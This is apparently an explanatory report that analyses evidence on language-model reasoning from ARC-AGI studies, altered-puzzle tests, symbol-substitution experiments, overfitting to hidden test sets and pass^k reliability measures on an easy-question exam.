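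Qwen3-32B scored 73% on the original problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 30% on the altered versions. When the researchers cut off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered problems rose to 51%, while its score on the originals fell to 29%. The model could evidently follow the new conditions more often than its usual score suggested, and long reasoning gave it more opportunity to revert to the familiar problem. Prompts that warned it against this, such as by stating that the question had no typing errors, raised its score on the altered problems only to between 36% and 43%.

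The test is limited because its 80 puzzle items are variations on just ten puzzles, a language model graded the answers to them, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. But answering a familiar puzzle instead of the one given, unlike skipping a row, is a fault in reasoning, so it counts against a claim that the model reasons well in general. This error is recognisable because the wrong answers match the solution to the famous version, and it should be rare on new puzzles that resemble nothing in the training data.

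### An experiment with five conditions

An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by giving a model the same 100 unpublished puzzles under five conditions, each in a fresh session. The results below are invented.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | Correct grids out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The puzzle | 70 |
| Correct answer | The puzzle and the correct output grid, introduced as a proposed answer | 85 |
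| Wrong answer | The puzzle and a plausible wrong grid, introduced in the same words | 50 |
| Rule only | The puzzle and the intended rule in words | Left open |
| Plain copying | The correct output grid and an instruction to reproduce it | 97 |

The correct answer raised the score from 70 to 85, when it could have raised it to 100. The share of the possible gain that the model achieved can be called its uptake:

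uptake = (85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 50%

An uptake of 50% means the supplied answers closed half of the gap. It doesn't show why the other half remained. It also doesn't show whether the model understood the answers it adopted, since a model that copied every grid without looking at the puzzle would have an uptake near 100%.

The wrong-answer condition helps to detect such blind copying. Suppose the model copied the supplied grid on a random half of the puzzles. It would score 85 with correct answers, as it did here, but only 35 with wrong ones, because it would abandon half of its 70 correct solutions. It actually scored 50, so it resisted wrong grids somewhat better than that policy would. It may have checked the grids against the demonstration pairs, or it may have relied on them mainly where it was unsure of its own answer, which would produce the same scores without any checking.

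The model failed on 3 grids when it only had to copy them, so copying errors probably explain about 3 of the 15 failures that remained when it had the correct answer. If 97 is the most it could have achieved, uptake rises to 15/27, or 56%. The estimate is rough, because copying a grid may be easier on its own than at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

The rule-only score would show where the model has difficulty. A score near 97 would mean that it can read the grids and apply the rule but has trouble finding the rule. A score still near 70 would mean that it is either misreading the grids or applying the rule incorrectly. Asking it to list the objects in each grid before answering would help distinguish between these two problems.

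To test for distrust, researchers can rerun the correct-answer condition with a statement that the grid has been verified and that the model may use it. A jump from 85 to 95 would mean that doubt about the answer, or about what the prompt required, had caused most of the failures. The wrong grids must not include that statement, because it would give the model good reason to use a wrong answer. Testing for reversion requires altered copies of well-known puzzles to compare with the unpublished ones.

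A total score doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. A score of 85 might consist of the original 70 correct answers plus 15 new ones, or of 65 of the originals plus 20 new ones, in which case the model corrected 67% of its failures but missed five puzzles it had previously solved. Researchers therefore have to compare results puzzle by puzzle. They also have to repeat the no-answer condition, because some answers change by chance. In Ni's experiment, 21.4% of the initially wrong answers were right on a second run without a note. Using that run as the baseline, the uptake of a bare correct note was (80.2 − 21.4) / (100 − 21.4), or about 75%. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, the baseline was 8.5% and the uptake was about 16%.

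A hundred puzzles is also a small sample. Only 30 of them leave room for improvement, and 15 corrections out of 30 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The sample is even smaller for the best models. A model that scores 95% on a set of 120 fails about six puzzles, so each one would move the measured uptake by 17 percentage points. An experiment on frontier models would need harder puzzles than those in ARC-AGI-2.

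### Whether a model can fail and how often it does

One well-documented case proves that a model can fail with the correct answer in its prompt. To show that the model often fails this way, researchers need to count all the trials, including the successes.

Suppose somebody runs a thousand trials and publishes five striking failures. The five examples show only that such failures happen. If the other 995 trials were successes, the failure rate is 0.5%, which is too low to call "often". If the other trials included less striking failures, the rate is higher, but readers can't tell from the five examples. Examples that spread on social media usually come without any record of the successful attempts.

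Most of the evidence on supplied answers, such as Ray's single puzzle, shows at most that a failure can occur. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) uses a single trial to trace a failure on ARC-AGI-3 to misreading of the screen. The paper presents this trial as a way to isolate the failure and does not try to estimate how often it occurs, yet its subtitle makes the general claim that perception "governs" the benchmark.

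A model that scores 95% has failed 5% of the items, so another failure does not contradict the score. It can still matter if the item is far easier than those the model passes, or if somebody has claimed that the model never makes that kind of mistake. In safety-critical work, a single failure may justify adding a check. To challenge the score itself, a critic would have to show that such failures are common on items like those in the benchmark, or that the model passed the benchmark by means other than reasoning.

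### Fodor's case for adversarial tests

Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that such failures are more informative than benchmark scores. Once companies compete on a benchmark, they fit their models to it, and the score stops being a good measure of anything else. Fodor therefore prefers adversarial items, which researchers choose or alter to make a model likely to fail. A model that has learned the structure of a problem should still solve it when someone rewords it or adds an irrelevant detail, while one that relies on surface patterns will often fail.

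Fodor's best example is an experiment with BERT, an early language model. BERT solved logical deduction problems almost perfectly when a single procedure generated both the training and test problems. When researchers generated the test problems by a slightly different procedure, its accuracy fell, and on the harder problems it came close to chance. People could see no difference between the two sets. A conventional benchmark would have missed this weakness, because it would have used test problems from the first procedure and recorded a near-perfect score.

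A common reply for ARC is that models fail mostly on puzzles that have very large grids or that people also find hard, which would suggest overload more than a lack of reasoning. anokas's data on ARC-AGI-1 support the part about size. Models up to o3 solved far fewer of the large puzzles than of the small ones, while human success rates barely depended on size. anokas also took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column, which doesn't change the idea of the puzzle. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

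Both sides can use this result. It shows that o1-mini could find these rules and failed for some other reason. But doubling the grid is the kind of irrelevant change that Fodor thinks a competent solver should withstand, and anokas grants that an artificial general intelligence ought to cope with it. They disagree partly about whether "reasoning" means finding the rule or applying it reliably at any size. The models are also old, and it isn't known whether the few ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that current frontier models fail follow the same pattern.

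Adversarial items also prove less because researchers select them to make models fail. A 60% failure rate on such items is weak evidence of the rate on ordinary items, just as a high score on a benchmark that companies have trained for is weak evidence of performance on other tasks. Fodor compares adversarial items to the trick questions that psychologists use to study biases in human judgement. People regularly fail those questions, yet few psychologists conclude that people cannot reason. Fodor argues that people slip because of limited memory or attention, whereas language models fail because they never learned the structure of the task. The evidence for this is good for BERT, but most of Fodor's other examples involve ChatGPT, GPT-4 and similar models, and Fodor acknowledged in February 2025 that reasoning models were too recent for any significant evaluation.

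### What a human control group would add

The argument assumes something about what anyone who can reason would do, but the studies of supplied answers tested only models. ARC Prize has established that people can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles unaided, but that doesn't show whether they would use an answer grid they were given. A human control group could test this by going through the same five conditions, with the same wording and a reward for correct answers.

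The human comparison should have two groups, one that sees the puzzles as coloured pictures and one that sees them as rows of digits, as a language model would. Wang and colleagues print the same puzzle in both forms to show how much harder the digits are for a person, though they did not measure the difference. People who had to type out 900 digits would surely make copying errors too. If the group working from digits had an uptake of 55%, a model's 50% would point to a difficult test. If both groups reached 95%, copying errors and distrust of the answer would not explain the model's score well.

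People would also be a useful comparison on altered questions. Psychologists have long known that a familiar method can keep a person from noticing a simpler one, which they call the Einstellung effect. Some readers of the infertile-rabbit puzzle would presumably start reciting the Fibonacci sequence. Jang and colleagues compare models only with other models, so their results don't show whether the models are more prone to this mistake than people are.

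People and models could get similar scores but fail for different reasons. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which compares reasoning models with people on ARC-style puzzles, treats this gap between performance and competence as a general problem for AI evaluation. A person who mistypes one cell of a 30-by-30 puzzle and a model that merges two of its shapes both score zero, so the individual errors are more informative than the totals.

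## Do high ARC-AGI scores come from the rules the puzzles were built to test?

ARC's scoring doesn't depend on how a solver arrived at its grid, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model has grasped the abstractions the puzzles were designed to test.

### The rules behind correct grids

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked three models to state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set in ARC's format meant to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, or 480 grids in all.

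The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each had one attempt per test grid, in a fresh session, and had to return an output grid and a rule in words. The researchers gave the puzzles once as rows of digits and once as images. For comparison, they used unpublished answers from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew the output grids and described their rules.

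The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the abstraction the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fit all the demonstration pairs but relied on something else, and wrong if it did not fit the pairs.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the values that appear least often, sort them as numbers and return the second smallest. This produced the correct grid, even though the digits are arbitrary labels for colours and their numerical order has no meaning. In an invented version of the puzzle, demonstration pairs that turn 3 5 8 into 5 and 1 4 9 into 4 fit both rules. The row 7 2 4 would distinguish the two rules, because its middle value is 2 and its second-smallest value is 4.

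The table below shows results at medium reasoning effort, with the models allowed to run Python code. The last four columns divide only the correct grids.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
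| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27% of o3's correct grids, 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people the figure was about 7%, but many of their rules were missing or too vague to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the comparison is uncertain because the human data are incomplete.

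A solver can produce the correct grid by luck while using the wrong rule. One puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes had only two plausible outputs, so a solver that hadn't found the intended rule would still get it right about half the time.

### Accuracy in text and in images

The table above leaves out cases where a model stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. Adding these cases from the same paper's percentages shows how often each model stated the intended rule across all 480 test grids.

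| Model | Accuracy, text | Stated the intended rule, text | Accuracy, images | Stated the intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When puzzles are presented as text, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 percentage points respectively. Models can reliably copy and edit rows of digits, so they can produce a finished grid from almost any rule that fits the examples, and some unintended rules happen to give the right output.

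Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, as its accuracy was slightly lower than the rate at which it stated the intended rule. This was partly because it often returned grids in the wrong format. Accepting other formats would raise its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%. Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that o3 was much better at finding the abstractions.

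The test grid catches many shortcuts. When o3's written rule was an intended one, its grid was correct 96% of the time, compared with only 55% when the rule was unintended. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. More test grids per task, each designed to separate the intended rule from likely shortcuts, would catch more.

When the puzzles are shown as images, accuracy understates ability because the models often misread the picture, getting the grid size wrong, placing objects slightly off or confusing colours. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. An answer that correctly removes the top and bottom objects but draws the remaining ones a cell too far to the left scores zero. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the correct grid. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%,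 probably because it could use image-processing code to read the grid.

### How far the stated rules can be trusted

A model's stated rule may not describe how it found its answer. The researchers checked whether each grid matched the rule the model gave for it, and over 90% did. The rules in those cases were therefore related to the answers, but a model could still have found the grid another way and then written a rule to fit it.

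Sorting the rules also takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules, and one of the paper's examples of a shortcut is open to dispute. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini recoloured each cell next to an empty area connected to the border of the grid. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues count this as a stand-in for the idea of containment, but a mathematician might well accept it as a definition of "outside". If many of the unintended rules are like this one, the table understates how much the models understood.

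The results are more reliable for overall proportions than for individual puzzles. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, the proportions hardly changed, but the rule given for a particular puzzle fell into the same class in all three runs only 54–56% of the time.

The human comparison is also weakened by the fact that people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to sort. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people who had to work from digits might use the same shortcuts. This problem disappears when the models also work from images, but 30% of o3's correct grids in that setting still came with an unintended or wrong rule. Gemini and Claude each got only about 30 grids right from images, too few for a useful comparison.

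The study shows that a model can outscore people on puzzles of this type while stating the intended rule less often than its score suggests. But all three models it tested date from 2025, and ConceptARC is easier than ARC-AGI-2, so the study can't show how often GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95%, states the intended rule.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

Because so many rules had relied on the digits, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues ran an experiment on the ARC-AGI puzzles themselves, reported in an appendix. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, 2 an ampersand, and so on. A solver that treats the digits as arbitrary labels should do equally well on both versions. They gave GPT-5.2 each version of the public evaluation tasks twice, at medium reasoning effort.

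| Public evaluation set | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.47% | 13.47% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 result is more reliable because the drop covers more tasks, about 55 of the 400 in the public set. On ARC-AGI-2, the drop was about nine of 120 tasks, and the two symbol runs differed from each other by four tasks.

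The researchers conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digit format, and that scores in that format overstate the models' more general abilities. They call the study preliminary, and the drop in scores has at least three other possible causes.

- *The symbols may split into tokens differently.* Digits with spaces or commas between them usually take one token each, whereas runs of punctuation often merge into a single token because they are common in computer code. Merged cells would be harder to count and line up. Spaces between the symbols would prevent most merging, so the size of this effect depends on the layout.
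- *Digits may simply be a better format.* Models have read countless tables of numbers that have nothing to do with ARC. When Land compared nine ways of writing the grids for a solver, including one with symbols, a poor choice cost about 10% of performance relative to comma-separated digits.
- *The model may remember some of the answers.* These are public tasks, and a model that had memorized an output grid as digits would find it harder to recall as symbols. This would be contamination, which is a different problem from reliance on a format.

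Shuffling the digits would help separate these causes. If every 3 became a 7, every 7 became a 1 and so on, the text would split into tokens the same way, but memorized grids and ARC's usual colour codes would no longer match. A similar drop in scores would point to training on ARC, while a much smaller drop would suggest that the symbols were the difficulty.

The experiment also tested only one model, GPT-5.2, at a modest effort setting. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, more than twice its score in the experiment. At the lower setting, it still kept over 80% of its ARC-AGI-1 score and about two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score when symbols replaced the digits, so familiarity with the digit format can't explain most of its success.

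### ARC Prize's claim about training data

The organisation that runs the benchmark also suspects that training has inflated the scores. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* asserted that frontier models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that they had adapted to this kind of puzzle in a way that would not carry over to other kinds. The organisation could not tell whether this was deliberate or measure how much it had raised scores. It repeated the claim in more detail that April in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next version of the benchmark.

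The published evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning while it solved a puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's website displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or any colours.

The model had evidently learned during training which digit stands for which colour in ARC, and it recognized the puzzle format from the layout of the numbers. Luck is a poor explanation, because even random guesses from the ten colour names, with no repeats, would match two colours to the right digits only once in 90 tries.

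That falls well short of showing that practice raised its score. ARC's tasks have been online since 2019, along with papers, code and forum posts that spell out the colours, so almost any training set that covers a large part of the web would include them. A person might likewise know the names of the chess pieces without having practised chess. Both papers also presented a replacement benchmark, which gave the foundation a reason to declare the old format no longer useful, although the claim also weakens the record of a test it had built.

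### How practice could defeat a private test

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could train a model on this kind of puzzle without ever seeing the hidden ones:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, keeping its written reasoning.
3. Check the solutions automatically and discard the wrong ones.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
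5. Repeat with the improved model.

ARC suits this loop because a computer can check a grid exactly, and the loop could produce millions of puzzles. Some of the material is already public. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) mentions a collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks and a program that produces endless variations on the 400 original training tasks. These papers don't establish that any AI company has run the loop, and the foundation presents it as a suspicion.

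A private test set keeps a model from memorizing the answers, but the model can still practise on very similar puzzles. How similar the practice puzzles are to the test puzzles depends partly on how many steps each puzzle combines. Suppose every puzzle applies a sequence of operations from a list of 100, and a model trains on a million random puzzles.

| Operations per puzzle | Possible sequences | Share of sequences that appear in training |
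|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | Practically all |
| 3 | 1 million | About 63% |
| 4 | 100 million | About 1% |

A hidden puzzle with two operations would almost certainly use a sequence that the model had practised about a hundred times, while one with four would almost always use a new sequence of familiar operations. Vahdati and colleagues note that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps, which makes that version easy to train for. ARC-AGI-2 combines more rules in each puzzle, so a model that solves it after heavy practice probably still has to combine known operations in new ways. Much of the dispute is over whether this counts as reasoning about new problems or as a well-practised skill.

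Chollet and colleagues matched the public and hidden ARC-AGI-2 sets so that a score on one would predict the score on the others. This made results easier to compare, but it also means practice on puzzles like the public ones prepares a model for the hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation now says that hidden puzzles should be of a different kind from any published puzzle.

Experiments on much smaller models show that practice can produce a narrow skill. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small models trained on puzzles from programs that each generate endless variations on one rule. The models reached substantial accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs, but their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers kept the rule and changed only the grid size.

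Some networks do well on ARC with no general training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won the foundation's top award for 2025, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. A network that small cannot hold a conversation or read a contract, so a specialized network can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without those general abilities.

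Other evidence counts against a simple version of the foundation's claim. If practice had made the puzzles routine, a model should solve them with little thought. But GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at its second-highest effort setting and 52.9% at its highest, and *ARC-AGI-3* itself reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The claim could still be true, because the suspected loop trains a model on written reasoning, which might teach it to think at length about coloured grids in particular. Both explanations therefore predict higher scores with more thinking time.

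### How repeated scoring wore out a hidden set

Hidden puzzles can also lose their value without a leak or practice on similar material, because each score gives competitors information about the puzzles. A competitor who changes a program and sees its score rise from 31 to 33 learns that the change helps it solve two more of the hidden puzzles, and will probably keep it. After many such changes, the program fits those puzzles better than it fits others of the same kind.

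Chollet and colleagues say that giving out roughly 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks created a substantial risk that systems would be adapted to those particular tasks. Some of the leaderboard progress may therefore have come from such adaptation.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 entries each have a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of the others. On 100 puzzles, a typical entry would score between 45 and 55, but the best of the 1,000 should score about 66. A team that kept that entry would seem to have gained 16 points but would lose them on a new set of puzzles. Real entries share most of their code and tend to solve the same puzzles, so the true effect was probably much smaller.

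ARC's format makes it somewhat harder to work out the correct answers from scores. A competitor on a yes-or-no test can flip one answer at a time and see whether the score rises, but on ARC they can only use the score to check a complete grid they have already guessed.

Kaggle uses the standard remedy for competition sites, showing entrants a live score on one part of the test data and revealing the score on the rest only at the end (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, 2026). ARC-AGI-2's 2025 competition did the same, using the semi-private set for interim scores and the private set for the final ranking.

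However, ARC Prize also scores commercial models on the semi-private set, and the set's 120 tasks were used heavily in the 2025 competition, which drew 15,154 entries. That use probably helped frontier models little, since the entries came from other people with far smaller systems. A company would gain more from repeated scores of its own models, but it receives far fewer of those than a competition gives out.

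### Land's results on unseen puzzles

If models or the systems around them had only adapted to the public tasks, their scores should drop on hidden ones. Land's system, in which models propose up to 29 solutions and GPT-5.2 judges them, is a good test case because Land states which tasks went into its design. Land developed the system on the public training tasks and did the final tuning on the public evaluation set.

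| Test set | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 76.1% | Land |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 72.9% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 94.5% | ARC Prize |

The score dropped only about three points from the public to the semi-private tasks, and factors other than overfitting could explain the drop. For the semi-private run, ARC Prize used a privacy setting that stops OpenAI from keeping the data but disables OpenAI's tools, so the models could not run and correct their code as they had on the public tasks. OpenAI's service was also unstable at the time. Land concludes that the system had overfitted very little.

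The sample is too small to be sure of that. With 120 tasks in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of the semi-private set to 14 points in favour of the public one. In 2024 the foundation treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. On its leaderboard that year, a system that retrained a model on each puzzle scored 62.8% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, while a system that had GPT-4o write thousands of programs scored 42% and 43%. The first system's gap is still hard to interpret, because the public tasks were generally easier than the hidden ones.

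The ARC-AGI-2 comparison is fairer because the designers matched its sets for difficulty and put most of the newly written tasks in the hidden sets. A system that depended on having seen the tasks before should have scored much lower on the hidden sets, but Land's system did not.

The system's 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence that Land had not tuned it to particular puzzles, because ARC Prize scored it on unseen tasks. Land also says that no ARC-AGI-1 tasks went into the design, which would make the score even more convincing. That claim is probably too strong, because Land used the ARC-AGI-2 training set, and *ARC Prize 2025* says that this set includes some ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

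But Land designed only the system, and other companies trained the models inside it. They include Gemini 3, the model family that used ARC's colour code unprompted, and GPT-5.2, whose score fell when symbols replaced the digits. If their makers had trained them on millions of ARC-like puzzles, Land's system would have done well on all three sets without Land tuning anything. The size of the gap depends on what raised the score:

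| What raised the score | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers to public tasks | Higher | Unchanged | Wider |
| Tuning to public tasks | Higher | Slightly higher or unchanged | Wider |
| Leaked semi-private tasks | Unchanged | Higher | Narrower or reversed |
| Practice on millions of similar puzzles | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Shortcuts that work across the ARC format | Higher | Higher | About the same |
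| Better general reasoning | Higher | Higher | About the same |

A small gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks is good evidence against heavy reliance on memorized public answers, unless a leak of the semi-private tasks has hidden the difference. But it doesn't show whether the scores come from practice, shortcuts or better reasoning, which are the explanations that matter most for the foundation's claim.

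Comparing public and semi-private scores also becomes less useful as scores rise. A model that scores 95% on the semi-private tasks can score at most five points higher on the public ones, which is less than the margin of error on 120 tasks.

Puzzles that differ in kind from the published ones would be a better test. The closest existing example is P-ARC, the set of new tasks in Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin*. GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid less than half as often on P-ARC as on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. A drop that large would be expected if the foundation's claim were true, but also if the new puzzles were harder, so the comparison needs human scores on both sets.

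## How stable are answers when an easy question is repeated or slightly changed?

Most benchmark scores come from asking a model each question once or twice, so a high score doesn't show whether the model would get the same easy question right on another day or after a small change. Researchers test this by repeating questions and by making controlled changes to them, called perturbations. An invented question shows the main ways to do this.

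| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana has 12 eggs and breaks 3. How many are whole? | 9 |
| Repetition | The identical question in a fresh session | 9 |
| New wording | Ana has a dozen egs. She breaks three of them. How many are whole? | 9 |
| New numbers | Ana has 15 eggs and breaks 4. How many are whole? | 11 |
| New condition | Ana has 12 eggs and boils 3. How many are whole? | 12 |

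If a model sometimes gets the identical question wrong, chance plays a part in its answers. If it fails only on the new wording, it is sensitive to details that shouldn't affect the answer. The last two changes alter the correct answer. New numbers test whether the model has a method that works beyond one example. The new condition makes that method wrong, because boiling an egg doesn't break it. A model that still subtracts 3 has answered a more familiar question instead of the one it was given.

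*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates tasks that models plainly fail from tasks on which their performance looks adequate but is unstable. Evaluators need to repeat or vary a task to detect instability, though a single run can reveal plain failure.

### Repeating a question: pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries, then has a simple formula, as does pass^k, the chance that all k are right:

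pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a model that is right 97% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart.

| Number of tries | At least one right (pass@k) | All right (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 16 | Practically 100% | 61.4% |

Which measure is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works needs only one success, so pass@4 is the relevant measure. Someone who lets a model process invoices unsupervised needs it to be right every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the same is true of tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, a task with 23 or more steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

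ARC-AGI-2 uses pass@2, which counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts is correct. A model with a 77.6% chance of solving each puzzle on each of two independent attempts would score 95%. If both attempts had to be right, it would score only 60%. GPT-6 Astra's published 95% therefore doesn't show how consistent it is, though its real single-attempt rate is probably well above 77.6%, because puzzles vary in difficulty and two failures on the same puzzle often have the same cause.

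The formulas assume that every question is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. Two models can each get 97% of 100 questions right on a single try and still have different pass^4 scores. If one has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each try, its pass^4 is 88.5%. If the other always answers the same 97 questions correctly and always fails the other three, its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 97%, because extra tries don't change its results. Comparing pass^k with the single-try score can therefore show whether a model's errors are spread out or concentrated on a few questions.

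### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that repeats questions and slightly changes them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 short prompts, which cover 20 elementary skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions about format. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter in each word.

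The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one seed question and three variations. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic. The correct answer can therefore differ between variations. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or code.

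Under the main measure, family pass^4, a family counts as correct only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. With six runs per prompt, researchers usually estimate pass^4 as the share of possible sets of four runs in which every answer is right. If Kelly and colleagues did the same, a prompt with one mistake in six runs scores one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets avoid the mistake.

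The top five models got 96–98% of the prompts right on single tries. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100% on this measure. The researchers call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

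### How much of the gap is arithmetic

A family requires 16 correct answers, so the average of 85.8% should be compared with 0.97¹⁶, or 61.4%, and not with the 88.5% that the formula gives for four tries at 97%. The top models did much better than they would have if their errors had fallen at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got 97.8% of single tries right, which would give 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%.

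Models with these single-try scores were therefore bound to show a large gap, unless their errors were concentrated in very few families. The gap isn't evidence of a weakness beyond the 2–4% of answers they got wrong. The same applies to the lowest result, 18.6%, because a model that was right 90% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would get all 16 answers right for only 18.5% of families.

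The top models did better than random errors would predict, so their errors must be concentrated. GPT-6.2 Astra lost credit equal to about 10 of the 136 families. If nearly all its errors fell in about that many families, it got roughly 29% of the answers in them wrong and almost everything else right. This is more useful to know than the overall error rate, because someone who deploys such a model could look for the few kinds of question it gets wrong and avoid or check them.

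The perfect scores on family pass@4 may also help to explain the errors. If the measure requires at least one correct answer to each of the four prompts, the top models were able to solve every prompt but did not do so on every attempt. If it requires only one correct answer anywhere in the family, almost any model would score close to 100%, so a perfect score is not very informative.

Family pass^4 also combines two kinds of instability. A model can fail a family because it occasionally gets each prompt wrong, or because it consistently gets one variation wrong. Kelly and colleagues therefore also calculate pass^4 for individual prompts. If a model's pass^4 is high on individual prompts but much lower on families, its errors fall on different prompts in different families, and most of them appear when the prompt is varied rather than repeated.

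People are not perfectly consistent either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This is below the top five models' 96–98%, though the models also had to answer the variations. If the raters' answers decided which questions stayed in the exam, as seems likely, 90.8% overstates people's accuracy. A single-attempt average also doesn't show how often a person would get all 16 answers right. The exam shows that the best models make mistakes on easy questions, but not that people make fewer.

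### Questions chosen because models had failed them

To build the exam, Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by new models, and used these to list the skills worth testing. They then wrote new seed questions and tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be simple and familiar to ordinary people, and a frontier model's failure on it had to be surprising. This left 321 seeds, and 136 families made it into the exam.

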